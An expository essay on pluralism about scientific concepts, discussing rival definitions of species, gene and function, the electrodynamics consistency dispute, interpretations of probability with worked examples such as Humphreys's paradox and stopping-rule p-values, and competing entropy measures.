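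Defining species by interbreeding does not work for organisms that reproduce asexually, including most microbes, and nobody can test whether two fossil organisms could have interbred. The definition also has a logical problem, because interbreeding is not transitive. In a ring species, population A breeds with its neighbor B, B breeds with C, and so on up to F, but A and F cannot interbreed. A biologist must either put A and F in the same species anyway or draw a species boundary between two neighbors that can interbreed.

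Phylogenetic definitions rely on shared descent instead. Roughly, a species is the smallest group with its own line of descent that biologists can recognize by a unique combination of traits. This works for asexual organisms, but it can split populations that interbreed freely if their lineages are distinguishable. Other definitions use ecological niches, genetic similarity or bodily form, and the taxonomist Richard Mayden counted 22 definitions. Mayr's definition is worth keeping because it gives a good account of what has held many sexual species together, but a biologist who used only that definition would have no species of asexual bacteria.

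### What holds a concept together

If the definitions disagree about which groups are species, it is not obvious why they count as definitions of one concept. Brigandt, in *The epistemic goal of a concept*, proposes that a scientific concept has three components: what the term refers to, the inferences and explanations it supports, and the goal that scientists pursue by using it. On this account, it is reasonable to change a definition if the new one serves that goal better, even if the term then refers to different things.

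Brigandt's main example is the gene. In the 1970s molecular biologists defined a gene as a continuous stretch of DNA, between a start signal and a stop signal, that codes for one product. The cell copies this stretch into RNA and usually uses this copy to build a protein. Biologists then found that cells often cut up the copy and join only some of the pieces. From a copy with usable pieces 1, 2 and 3, a cell might build one protein using all three and another using only 1 and 3. A biologist could call this one gene with two products or two genes in the same place. Cells can also combine RNA from different chromosomes to build a single protein, and a biologist could say that this protein is coded for by two genes or by one gene in two parts.

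Researchers who study RNA often count genes differently from those who study proteins. Brigandt argues that they still share a concept, because they all want to explain how DNA codes for its products. They count differently because each group is interested in a particular part of that process.

Scientists can even keep using a term for much the same purposes after its definition changes completely. Brigandt (2006), in *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts*, describes how early nineteenth-century anatomists identified homologous structures, which are corresponding parts of different species. They matched the bones of a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper by their relative positions. Some thought the bones corresponded because they followed an abstract blueprint, perhaps in the mind of God. After Darwin, biologists defined homology by descent from the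 same structure in a common ancestor. They could build on the correspondences that earlier anatomists had found, since these were among Darwin's main evidence for common ancestry.

Goals also change, which is a difficulty for Brigandt's account. Early geneticists used the gene to explain patterns of inheritance, such as why some flies have pink eyes, while molecular biologists want to know what happens inside a cell. Brigandt replies that the goal changed gradually, and that each change of definition was reasonable given the goal just before it. This explains how biologists got from one concept to the other, but a series of small, reasonable steps can still end at a different concept. Whether biologists share a goal also depends on how broadly it is described. Nearly all geneticists want to explain heredity, but only some want to predict the sequence of a protein, so a shared goal is weaker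 evidence of unity than a shared theorem.

In some cases a shared goal makes an exact definition unnecessary. Biologists disagree about what counts as an evolutionary novelty, including whether the fingers and toes of land animals are new or are modified parts of fish fins. Brigandt thinks this disagreement does little harm, because biologists use the term mainly to identify a set of questions about how new structures arise. They can answer those questions without first classifying every trait as novel or not novel, though they would need an exact definition if classification were their goal.

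### One question that needs several definitions

Many pluralists assign each definition a separate set of questions. In *Integrative Pluralism for Biological Function*, Cusimano and Sterner argue that answering a single question can require several definitions at once. They adapt this view, called integrative pluralism, from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who studied how biologists combine models with incompatible simplifications to explain the division of labor in insect colonies.

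One example is the word *function*. The evolutionary function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favored it in the past. The causal-role function of a part is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. The propensity function of a trait is an effect that helps its bearers survive and reproduce now, and so helps predict how common the trait will be in the next generation.

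Suppose selection has favored a protein for two tasks, and any mutation that makes it better at one task makes it worse at the other. A copying error then gives an organism a second copy of the protein's gene. Each copy can now specialize in one task, and the duplication spreads through the population. To explain why it spread, a biologist needs all three kinds of function. The original gene's evolutionary functions are the two tasks. The causal roles of the protein's building blocks explain why a single protein could not do both tasks well. The duplication's propensity function explains why selection favored it once the copies began to specialize.

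Taxonomists sometimes combine definitions of *species* in a similar way. Brigandt reports that yeast specialists may first classify a new strain by its form, then refine the result with ecological or genetic definitions, and with interbreeding if the yeast is sexual.

The protein example refutes the claim that each sense of *function* belongs to its own set of questions. It is much weaker evidence for keeping one word, because nearly every explanation combines several concepts, and the protein explanation would work just as well if the three kinds of function had unrelated names. Cusimano and Sterner raise this difficulty and reply that new technical terms take effort to learn and enforce, and that biologists can already say "evolutionary function" or "role function" when they need to be precise.

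### The case for dropping the word

Some pluralists conclude that scientists should stop using a word once it has several legitimate definitions. In the 1990s the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky proposed replacing *species* with *biospecies*, *phylospecies* and *ecospecies*, for groups held together by interbreeding, common descent and ecological selection respectively. He argued that these groups share no feature that distinguishes them from other groupings of organisms. He later decided that *species* was too entrenched to remove and that biologists could keep using it if they were careful.

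Taylor and Vickers defend selective eliminativism, the view that people should drop an ambiguous term in contexts where its ambiguity misleads. They think that using such a term carefully is not enough and that removing it everywhere is too much. They offer two heuristics for deciding when to drop a term. Other things being equal, the case for dropping it is stronger the more theoretical roles it has, because it probably means something slightly different in each. The case is also stronger the more an argument depends on the term, because a small difference in meaning can then reverse the conclusion.

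Materials scientists, for example, may call something "hard" because it resists scratching, denting or breaking. A diamond resists scratching, but a hammer can shatter it. Where the difference matters, an engineer can write "resists scratching" instead of "hard" without losing any meaning. The word is harmless elsewhere, such as in a complaint about a hard mattress.

Taylor and Vickers's main example is a dispute about whether classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of electric charges and fields, is consistent. An accelerating charge loses energy by giving off radiation. But physicists usually calculate a charge's path from outside fields alone, ignoring the effect of its own field. In that calculation, all the work done by the outside fields goes into the charge's motion, which leaves no energy for the radiation. In 2005 the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that the theory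 is therefore inconsistent, and Gordon Belot and others disagreed.

Whether classical electrodynamics is inconsistent depends on what the name covers. If it includes this way of calculating, together with the conservation of energy, there is a contradiction. If it includes only the basic equations for fields and forces, the argument fails. Vickers later argued that Frisch and Belot agreed about almost everything in the theory and reached opposite conclusions because they meant slightly different things by its name. Both could have accepted a statement that left the name out, such as "physicists use these assumptions together, and they cannot all be true." Taylor and Vickers admit that claims worded this way are harder to make sound important. Frisch wrote in 2008 that the inconsistency was less telling than the earlier discussions had suggested.

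Taylor and Vickers argue that keeping a word and stipulating its meaning each time may not prevent misunderstanding. Frisch stipulated in his book that "theory" would refer to the scheme physicists use to model charged particles and fields, but critics still objected that the theory was consistent. Readers already have their own idea of what a word means, and may overlook a stipulation or think it is wrong. Taylor and Vickers add that using a word with several stipulated meanings is confusing unless the writer says which one applies, and that a writer who does say so no longer needs the word.

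*Theory* is probably an especially hard word to redefine by stipulation. Magnus, in *What species can teach us about theory*, argues for pluralism about it by analogy with *species*, so Frisch's readers had several established meanings to fall back on. Stipulation causes much less trouble in mathematics. Some algebra textbooks require a ring, which is a set with suitable rules for addition and multiplication, to contain an element that behaves like the number 1, and others do not. The even numbers are therefore a ring in some books but not in others. Authors state their choice at the start. A proof can use only what the definition states, so a reader who assumes something else will find a step that does not follow. Stipulation should therefore work better for formal definitions than the electrodynamics dispute suggests, at least until someone reports the results outside mathematics in ordinary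 words.

### What dropping a word can cost

Giving rival concepts separate names sometimes settles a dispute. Physicists now call the two quantities at issue in the eighteenth-century *vis viva* dispute momentum and kinetic energy, and they no longer argue about which was the true force of a moving body. But a shared word lets people in different fields use one another's results, and they may lose that ability if each field has its own vocabulary.

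Molecular biologists have more exact terms than *gene*, such as *exon* for a piece of a gene that the cell keeps when it edits the RNA copy. Brigandt argues that using only such terms would make it hard to state anything general enough for researchers in other contexts to use. A rough understanding of *gene* is enough for many statements. For the rest, readers can usually tell from the context which meaning the writer intends, though a reader who does not know the context may misunderstand.

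*Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism* (Brigandt 2002) makes a similar case for *species*. Many claims in ecology and evolutionary theory use the word without depending on a particular definition. The Lotka–Volterra model, for example, applies to a predator population and a prey population whether interbreeding or descent sets their boundaries. Brigandt would drop a general term only if it could no longer appear in generalizations across fields, or if the reason for introducing it had proved mistaken and its replacements served unrelated purposes.

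Replacement terms for *species* may also need replacing. Ereshefsky's *biospecies* covers several definitions based on interbreeding, and Brigandt asks why Ereshefsky does not eliminate that word too. Odenbaugh points out in *Threading the Needle* that the species category also matters outside biology, because the US Endangered Species Act and Canada's Species at Risk Act presuppose that it exists. If biologists denied that, it would be unclear what these laws protect.

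These are strong reasons against removing *species* or *gene* from biology altogether (which Taylor and Vickers do not propose), but much weaker reasons for keeping either word in an argument whose conclusion depends on it. A biologist can write "species" in a field guide and "populations that do not interbreed" in a paper about whether two groups of mosquitoes are distinct.

### Objections to pluralism

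Pluralism can seem to allow any definition, since the person proposing it can usually think of a purpose for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) reports that many pluralists distinguish their view from relativism by insisting on standards that hold within a context, although many relativists accept such standards too.

Pluralists do reject some definitions. One definition of a living fossil is a kind of organism that scientists knew from fossils before they found it alive. Brigandt relays the complaint that this makes an organism's status depend on accidents of discovery. For species, Brigandt argues that the general concept sets the standard, because any definition must help explain why organisms seem to come in distinct groups. Biologists largely rejected a proposal to classify organisms by overall similarity without regard to evolution, partly because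 it meant giving up on explaining these groups. Such standards are useful only if people cannot choose a definition's purpose after seeing what it does. A good test is whether a definition leads to results that people who prefer another definition also accept, as Lewis's definition of acids does for aluminum chloride.

Another objection is that pluralists may stop looking for equivalences between definitions too early. In 1934 a pluralist could have welcomed Church's λ-definability and Gödel's general recursiveness as two legitimate definitions, each with its own uses, and seen no reason to try to prove them equivalent. Taylor and Vickers ask why anyone should try to make do with one definition, given that none will be correct or best for everything. One answer, from the history of computability, is that a proof of equivalence lets people use every result about one definition for the other.

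Pluralists can reply that they do not have to forbid the search for a single definition. Some regard the coexistence of rivals as temporary, a way for a scientific community to keep several options open until one proves right. Cusimano and Sterner claim only that nobody has yet unified the senses of *function*. They discuss one attempt, on which a trait has a function if it helps maintain an organized system that in turn helps maintain the trait. They object that applying this definition requires knowing how nearly all of an organism's parts depend on one another, which nobody can learn from a fossil. They also examine attempts to derive every sense of *function* from a single core definition, and concede that a version without the faults they find would have as much support as their own view. This form of pluralism is sensible, but it is weaker than the claim that the term has no single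 right definition.

The most serious objection is that pluralists choose examples that favor their view. Taylor and Vickers use a list of twenty terms to help argue that pluralism will gain ground for other concepts too, though they call this part of their argument crude. But they chose the terms because pluralism about them had already gained ground. The list omits *prime number* and *computable function*, as well as words that scientists abandoned because their rival definitions proved unproductive, so it is a poor guide to how often pluralism succeeds. It is also weak evidence about formal definitions in particular, since few of the twenty terms have mathematically exact rival definitions, with *probability* the clearest exception.

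The examples also come disproportionately from biology. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, observes that the philosopher John Dupré's main arguments for pluralism all draw on debates about species, and proposes a more unified conception of species instead. Brigandt claims only that the account of goals fits central concepts, at least in biology, that have changed over time. Arguments for one right definition can also rely on unrepresentative examples. Cusimano and Sterner complain that philosophers have often made a single definition look reasonable by surveying a small or unusual sample of a word's uses. A fair test would choose the terms without knowing how their definitions had fared, for example by taking every technical term in the index of an old textbook. Without such a sample, the cases can show that pluralism is sometimes right, but not how often.

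### Five questions that separate the views

When a concept's definitions have not converged, some people hold that one of them is right, pluralists accept several, and eliminativists would drop the word. One way to test these views is to check whether results carry over between definitions. If a theorem proved under one definition remains true or nearly true under the others, the definitions may well be versions of one concept, and there is little reason to drop the word. If results rarely carry over, sharing a name makes it easy to apply them where they do not hold.

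Pluralists also expect each rival definition to answer a different question, as the Brønsted–Lowry and Lewis definitions do. If two definitions are meant to answer exactly the same question and give different answers, being useful for other questions does not justify the one that answers it worse.

People who believe a concept has one right definition expect further mathematics to unite the rivals, either through proofs that they are equivalent or through a more general definition that includes them as special cases. A long search that produces only more definitions is evidence against this view, and a proof that no definition can meet all the requirements is much stronger evidence.

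Scholars also disagree about whether a concept needs a shared core. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz argues that every definition of *species* treats species as segments of lineages of populations, which would give the concept a core. Brigandt holds that a common goal is enough. Ereshefsky found no important common feature and inferred that the general term was not theoretically useful. A term with no shared core that remained useful across several fields would be a counterexample to that inference.

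Pluralists also have to deal with cases where legitimate definitions conflict and someone has to act. Polar bears can interbreed with Alaskan brown bears. If this made them one species, polar bears could be close to extinction without counting as an endangered species. Many biologists would reject that result and classify them separately, but a pluralist who agrees has to explain why one legitimate definition should prevail over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a warning that disorder in species classification makes efforts to protect biodiversity less effective. It adds that imposing one standard also has drawbacks, because somebody has to decide whose concerns the standard will serve.

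## Probability: one calculus, several meanings

Scientists have calculated with probabilities for more than three centuries without agreeing on what a probability is. Whether a result carries over from one rival definition to another depends mainly on whether both obey the same axioms.

### Kolmogorov's axioms

As Psillos and Stergiou (2024) recount in *Probability and Induction*, Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 answered a challenge from David Hilbert, who wanted mathematicians to treat probability axiomatically, as they treat geometry. The axioms start from a set Ω of possible outcomes. An event is a set of outcomes, so for one roll of a die the event "even" is {2, 4, 6}. The events must form a field, which means that Ω is an event, the complement of any event is an event, and the union of any two events is an event. A probability function P gives each event a number such that:

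1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen.

The third axiom is finite additivity, which Kolmogorov strengthened to countable additivity for infinite collections of events. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. For example, the first head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss 1 with probability 1/2, on toss 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1.

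The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B)/P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0. Bayes's theorem follows directly and lets people reverse a conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B).

The axioms don't determine the initial probabilities. A die that lands six with probability 0.9 satisfies them as well as a fair die does. An interpretation of probability has to explain where the numbers come from and what they measure.

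### What the numbers might measure

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known statement of the classical interpretation, which defines the probability of an event as the number of equally possible cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of such cases. This works well for dice and cards, because their makers aim for symmetry. Elsewhere, people can divide up the possibilities in more than one way and get different probabilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the side of a cube is at most half a foot with probability 1/2. But cubes of that size have faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot and volumes of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot. Someone who treats all areas as equally likely therefore gets 1/4 for the same event, and someone who treats all volumes as equally likely gets 1/8.

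This problem also arises in physics. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If it matters which particle is which, there are four arrangements, and two of them put both particles in the same state, so the probability of sharing a state is 1/2. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. Photons behave as if the answer is 2/3, while for electrons it is 0, because two electrons never share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could have worked this out without evidence, although the classical interpretation implies that they could.

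On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone happens to believe. This suits questions such as how strongly trial evidence supports a guilty verdict. Rudolf Carnap developed the most systematic version. One of his measures can be applied to three objects, a, b and c, each of which either has a property F or lacks it. The measure divides the total probability equally among the four possible numbers of F's, from zero to three, and then divides each share equally among the arrangements with that number. The arrangement in which all three are F gets 1/4, and the one in which only a and b are F gets 1/12. Before any evidence, c is F with probability 1/2. Observing that a is F raises this to 2/3. If all eight arrangements were equally probable, the same observation would leave it at 1/2.

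Infinitely many other measures also allow people to learn from experience, and logic does not seem to single one out. Carnap later accepted a whole family of them, with a parameter λ. If sⱼ of the first s observations were of type j, out of k possible types, then the next observation is of type j with probability

(sⱼ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

If a die lands six in 5 of its first 10 rolls, the probability of a six on the next roll is 0.375 for λ = 6 and about 0.21 for λ = 60. A larger λ gives the evidence less weight, and it is hard to see how logic could determine the right weight.

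Frequentists define the probability of an attribute as the proportion of cases that have it. Insurers reason this way when they estimate how many of their customers will die in a given year. But if only actual cases count, a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. A person also belongs to many groups with different frequencies. The proportion who live to 80 differs between nonsmokers and men, so a man who doesn't smoke seems to have several probabilities of reaching that age.

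Partly because of such problems, some frequentists define probability as the limit that the frequency approaches in an infinite series of trials. Landsman (2023) notes in *Typical = random* that one of them, Richard von Mises, started by defining what makes a series random and then derived probabilities from that. But a finite record of tosses is compatible with any limit. Von Mises accepted that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person.

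Karl Popper wanted to make sense of the probabilities of single events in quantum mechanics, such as the probability of 1/2 that a particular radium atom decays within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce a result. Critics usually object that this explains very little, because "propensity" may just be a label for whatever produces the frequencies.

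In the subjective interpretation, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability is a person's degree of belief. De Finetti measured it by the price at which the person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose only one runner can win a race, and someone's prices are 0.5 for a win by Ann, 0.4 for a win by Bob and 0.8 for a win by either. An opponent can sell this person the two separate bets for a total of 0.9 and buy the combined bet from them for 0.8. The payoffs cancel whoever wins, so the person is certain to lose 0.1. People whose prices obey the probability axioms can't be forced into a certain loss this way.

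The subjective interpretation covers elections and other events that happen only once, and it fits naturally into decision theory. Its main difficulty is that someone can obey all the probability axioms and still start out 99.9 percent sure of something absurd.

In 1945, Carnap distinguished two concepts of probability, degree of confirmation and long-run relative frequency, and regarded both as legitimate. "Given these clouds, it will probably rain" does not contradict "it rarely rains here", because the two statements are about different things. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis agreed that there are two legitimate concepts but thought Carnap had picked slightly the wrong pair. Lewis preferred credence, a reasonable person's degree of belief, and chance, a physical probability that a single event can have.

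Carnap's proposal settles disputes between people who want different concepts, but not between people who want the same one. Frequentists and propensity theorists both want to define physical probability, but they disagree about what it is. Ramsey and the economist John Maynard Keynes both asked how probability relates to rational belief, but Ramsey rejected Keynes's logical probabilities because he could not perceive the relations they were supposed to measure.

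### Whether all the interpretations obey the axioms

People often say that the interpretations of probability share one calculus and differ only in its meaning. A comment under the blog post *What is probability?* quotes the philosopher Donald Gillies, who wrote in 2000 that there was "almost complete consensus" about the mathematics and wide disagreement about the philosophy.

For finite sets of outcomes, the different meanings of probability largely share one calculus. Laplace's ratios, frequencies in a finite population, Carnap's degrees of confirmation and the prices of a careful bettor all satisfy the three finite axioms, so any theorem that follows from those axioms holds for all four. A doctor can apply Bayes's theorem to counts of patients or to degrees of belief, and the same inputs will give the same answer.

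Limiting frequencies do not satisfy the full set of axioms, because countable additivity can fail. Suppose an infinite series of trials produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each exactly once. The limiting frequency of each number is 0, so these frequencies add up to 0. But every trial produces some number, so the limiting frequency of getting any number at all is 1.

A further problem is that two events can each have a limiting frequency even though their joint occurrence has none. Suppose the trials come in pairs. Event A happens on the second trial of every pair, and event B happens on exactly one trial of every pair, so each has a limiting frequency of 1/2. For the first ten pairs B happens on the second trial, for the next hundred on the first, for the next thousand on the second, and so on. The frequency with which A and B happen together keeps swinging between roughly 0.05 and 0.45.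 The events that have limiting frequencies therefore do not even form a field.

De Finetti also rejected countable additivity, though he was a subjectivist. He thought a person could reasonably regard every whole number as equally likely to be drawn, which requires giving each number probability 0.

Other authors object to Kolmogorov's treatment of conditional probability. Suppose a computer picks a number between 0 and 1, with no part of the range favored, and someone learns that the number is either 0.2 or 0.7. Each now seems to have probability 1/2, but Kolmogorov's ratio is 0/0. Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi took conditional probability as basic and wrote axioms for it directly. The familiar ratio then follows as a theorem in ordinary cases, so most calculations change little.

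### Humphreys's paradox

Propensities may violate even the finite rules of probability, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985. *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* (Humphreys 2004) illustrates the problem with influenza. Someone who meets a carrier has a certain propensity to catch the disease. Bayes's theorem reverses this and gives the probability that someone with influenza met a carrier earlier. That number makes sense as a frequency or a degree of belief, but it is odd to say that having influenza today gives someone a tendency to have met a carrier last week.

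Humphreys derives a formal contradiction from an experiment with photons and a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Suppose a photon has a propensity of 0.5 to reach the mirror, and a propensity of 0.5 to pass through if it does and 0 if it doesn't. By Bayes's theorem, a photon that passed through had reached the mirror with probability 1. Humphreys also assumes that later events don't affect the propensities of earlier ones, so the propensity to reach the mirror is still 0.5 even given that the photon later passes through, which contradicts the value of 1.

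Humphreys concludes that propensities are not standard probabilities, and in *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) goes further, denying that all the interpretations share one mathematical theory. On this view, each approach has its own subject matter, whose structure determines the appropriate calculus.

Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, replies by defending a different kind of propensity, the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies over a long series. If someone repeats the photon experiment 1,000 times, about 500 photons reach the mirror and about 250 pass through. Every photon that passes through has first reached the mirror. The probability of 1 then describes what the apparatus tends to produce over many repetitions, so nothing has to influence the past.

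Humphreys considers a similar reply about single experiments, according to which the initial set-up has a propensity to produce both events together. He objects that this reply saves the calculus by giving up what made conditional propensities tendencies. Suárez (2014) raises another objection to Gillies in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, which is that if the physical conditions explain the frequencies, it is unclear why the propensity should belong to a long series. Suárez would keep Kolmogorov's axioms for probabilities and treat propensities as the physical properties that explain those probabilities, so propensities need not obey the axioms.

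New axioms help only partly. Lyon (2014), in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, finds that Rényi's system avoids Humphreys's paradox because it allows a conditional probability to exist without its reverse. But Lyon argues that all the main systems sometimes require conditional probabilities between events that have no propensity relation to each other.

Gillies is probably right that a set-up's tendency to produce frequencies obeys the finite calculus, and Humphreys is probably right that one event's tendency to cause another cannot simply be reversed. So the subject matter affects the calculus, as Humphreys says. But the approaches are not all separate subjects, because most of them satisfy the same finite axioms and several results connect them.

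### Results that link the interpretations

Lewis connected chance with belief through what he called the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any admissible evidence compatible with X. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. Then

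C(A | X and E) = x.

For example, someone who is certain that a coin has a 50 percent chance of heads should be 50 percent confident of heads, even if it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That record matters only as evidence about the chance. A report from someone who saw the toss land is inadmissible, because it bears on the result directly. People who are unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by how confident they are in it. Lewis imagines someone who is 27 percent confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent confident that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent confident that it is 80 percent. That person should be 62 percent confident of heads.

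The Principal Principle is a rule for reasonable belief rather than a theorem, and Lewis supported it mainly by asking readers whether such answers seemed obviously right. If it is correct, it supports the claim that chances obey the finite axioms, because reasonable degrees of belief obey them and must match known chances. Humphreys's argument supports the opposite conclusion, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "propensity" may cover two things, one that guides belief and obeys the axioms and a causal one that does not.

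The laws of large numbers connect probability with frequency. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p on every toss, independently of the other tosses. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that the proportion of heads in n tosses differs from p by more than ε approaches 0 as n grows. For a fair coin, the probability that the proportion is between 0.48 and 0.52 is about 0.38 after 100 tosses and more than 0.9999 after 10,000.

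This version requires only finite additivity, so it holds under nearly every interpretation of probability, though the meaning of 0.9999 differs. A subjectivist takes it as a degree of confidence, and a frequentist takes it as the proportion of 10,000-toss experiments that would fall in the range. In a stronger version, for infinite sequences, the proportion converges to p with probability 1. The standard proof of this uses countable additivity. Neither version reduces probability to frequency, because the conclusion of each is itself a statement about probability. A fair coin could land heads forever, although the probability of this is 0.

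De Finetti did not believe in physical chances, so he needed another explanation of why people should learn from frequencies. His representation theorem provides one. A person's beliefs about a series of tosses are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference, so that heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that if someone's beliefs about an unending series are exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability

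∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ), with the integral running from θ = 0 to θ = 1.

Someone who believes in chance would make the same calculation if they thought the coin had a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads and μ described their opinion about θ. The two people can therefore agree on every prediction about the tosses and learn from the results in the same way, though only the believer in chance thinks θ is a property of the coin.

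If μ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, three heads in a row have probability 1/4, and two heads followed by a tail have probability 1/12. Carnap's measure gave the same numbers for the three objects. It also agrees with Laplace's rule that after N successes in a row the next trial succeeds with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 2/3 after one success. In this case the classical, logical and subjective interpretations all give the same prediction.

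De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. If someone draws both balls at random from an urn holding one red ball and one blue ball, their beliefs about the colors are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws could make the colors certain to differ. The theorem also doesn't determine μ or require beliefs to be exchangeable. For example, someone who thinks a coin is wearing down with each toss has good reason to care about the order of the results.

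### An experiment with two p-values

Disagreement about probability can change the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose a researcher who suspects that a coin favors heads gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. Many researchers would report a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme. By a common convention, they reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the p-value is below 0.05.

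If the researcher planned to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least as extreme as the one observed are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. These make up 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 299/4096, or about 0.073, and the researcher does not reject fairness.

If the researcher instead planned to stop at the third tail, a result is at least as extreme if the third tail takes 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences. The p-value is 67/2048, or about 0.033, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair from the same tosses.

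A Bayesian starts with a prior probability distribution over θ, the coin's chance of heads, and updates it by Bayes's theorem. For each θ, the probability of the result is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the other. Considered as a function of θ, this probability is called the likelihood function. The two plans' likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes's theorem. With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin does not favor heads falls from 0.5 to about 0.046 under either plan.

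Frequentists and Bayesians agree that the arithmetic behind both p-values and the Bayesian calculation is correct, but they disagree about whether θ, the coin's bias, can have a probability. Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, distinguishes two uses of "the probability of A given B". The first is the ratio in Kolmogorov's definition, which requires B to have a probability. In the second, which is common in statistics, B gives the value of a parameter such as θ. Frequentists use the phrase in the second way because they regard the coin's bias as a fixed fact, not the result of repeated trials. They therefore have no prior to put into Bayes's theorem.

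Frequentists have good reason to care about the stopping plan. Someone who rejects fairness only when a correctly calculated p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly reject at most 5 percent of fair coins, but the correct calculation depends on the plan. A researcher who keeps tossing a fair coin and recalculates the p-value after each toss, as if the number of tosses had been fixed in advance, will eventually get one below 0.05.

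Bayesians can reply that their method limits such errors too. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the hypothesis that a coin is fair and some alternative. If the coin is fair, the probability that the odds against fairness ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1/20, however long the tossing goes on. Frequentists accept this theorem. But it applies only when the prior stays fixed, and some Bayesian methods choose the prior by a formula that depends on the experimental plan. People who use those methods may also reach different conclusions from the same tosses.

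The two methods address different questions, as pluralists would expect. The p-value is part of a procedure that limits how often researchers make a certain mistake, while the Bayesian calculation shows how confident a person with a given prior should be about this coin. But someone still has to make one decision about whether to keep using the coin, and the calculus alone does not determine which answer to act on.

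### Whether probability needed agreement

This history can be read as showing that probability flourished despite disagreement about what it was, or that it flourished because mathematicians agreed on the calculus in 1933 and only its meaning remained open.

The date of Kolmogorov's axioms is a problem for the second reading. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat analyzed games of chance in the seventeenth century, Laplace published his account of probability in 1814, and Ludwig Boltzmann used probabilities to explain entropy in 1877. Much of modern statistics is also older than the axioms. But people were already adding and multiplying probabilities by largely the same rules before Kolmogorov. He organized those rules and extended them to infinite sets of events, where the interpretations are most likely to disagree about additivity.

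The second reading is therefore more convincing if the agreement is about the finite rules and began long before 1933. It explains why a subjectivist can use an insurer's calculations and why the arithmetic of the two p-values is undisputed. The first reading is still right that people didn't have to agree on what the numbers mean for any of this.

Large samples also help because they often make the choice of method unimportant. With 900 heads and 300 tails, the p-value is far below one in a billion under either stopping plan, and a Bayesian with an even prior is practically certain that the coin favors heads. With only 12 tosses, the researcher still has to decide whether the stopping plan matters.

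## Entropy and information: what each measure is for

People who disagree about what probability means can usually agree on a calculation. With entropy, the formulas themselves differ. The most widely used one comes from the engineer Claude Shannon, who published it in 1948 in a theory of communication and borrowed the name from physics, where Gibbs's entropy has the same form. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the Shannon entropy of the distribution is

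H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. Natural logarithms, which physicists prefer, give it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a family of entropies, with one member for each positive value of q other than 1:

R_q = log₂(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q).

As q grows without limit, Rényi entropy approaches the min-entropy, which depends only on the most probable outcome:

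H_min = −log₂(max pᵢ).

In 1988 the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed another family for statistical mechanics:

S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1).

Havrda and Charvát had already published a version that differs from this one only by a factor that depends on q (Amigó, Keller and Unakafova, 2022, *On Entropy, Entropy-Like Quantities, and Applications*).

All these entropies are zero when one outcome is certain, and for a fixed number of outcomes they are greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Between these extremes they can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders.

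### Harder to encode but easier to guess

Suppose distribution P gives probability 1/2 to one outcome and 1/128 to each of 64 others, while Q gives probability 1/8 to each of 8 outcomes. The Shannon entropy is 4 bits for P and 3 bits for Q. The min-entropy is 1 bit for P and 3 bits for Q.

Shannon entropy matters to anyone storing or sending the outcomes. Shannon's coding theorem shows that the best unambiguously decodable code has an average length L of at least H and less than H + 1 binary digits per outcome. For P, an engineer can use 0 for the likely outcome and 1 followed by six more digits for each of the others, which gives an average length of (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(7) = 4 digits. For Q, three digits per outcome are enough.

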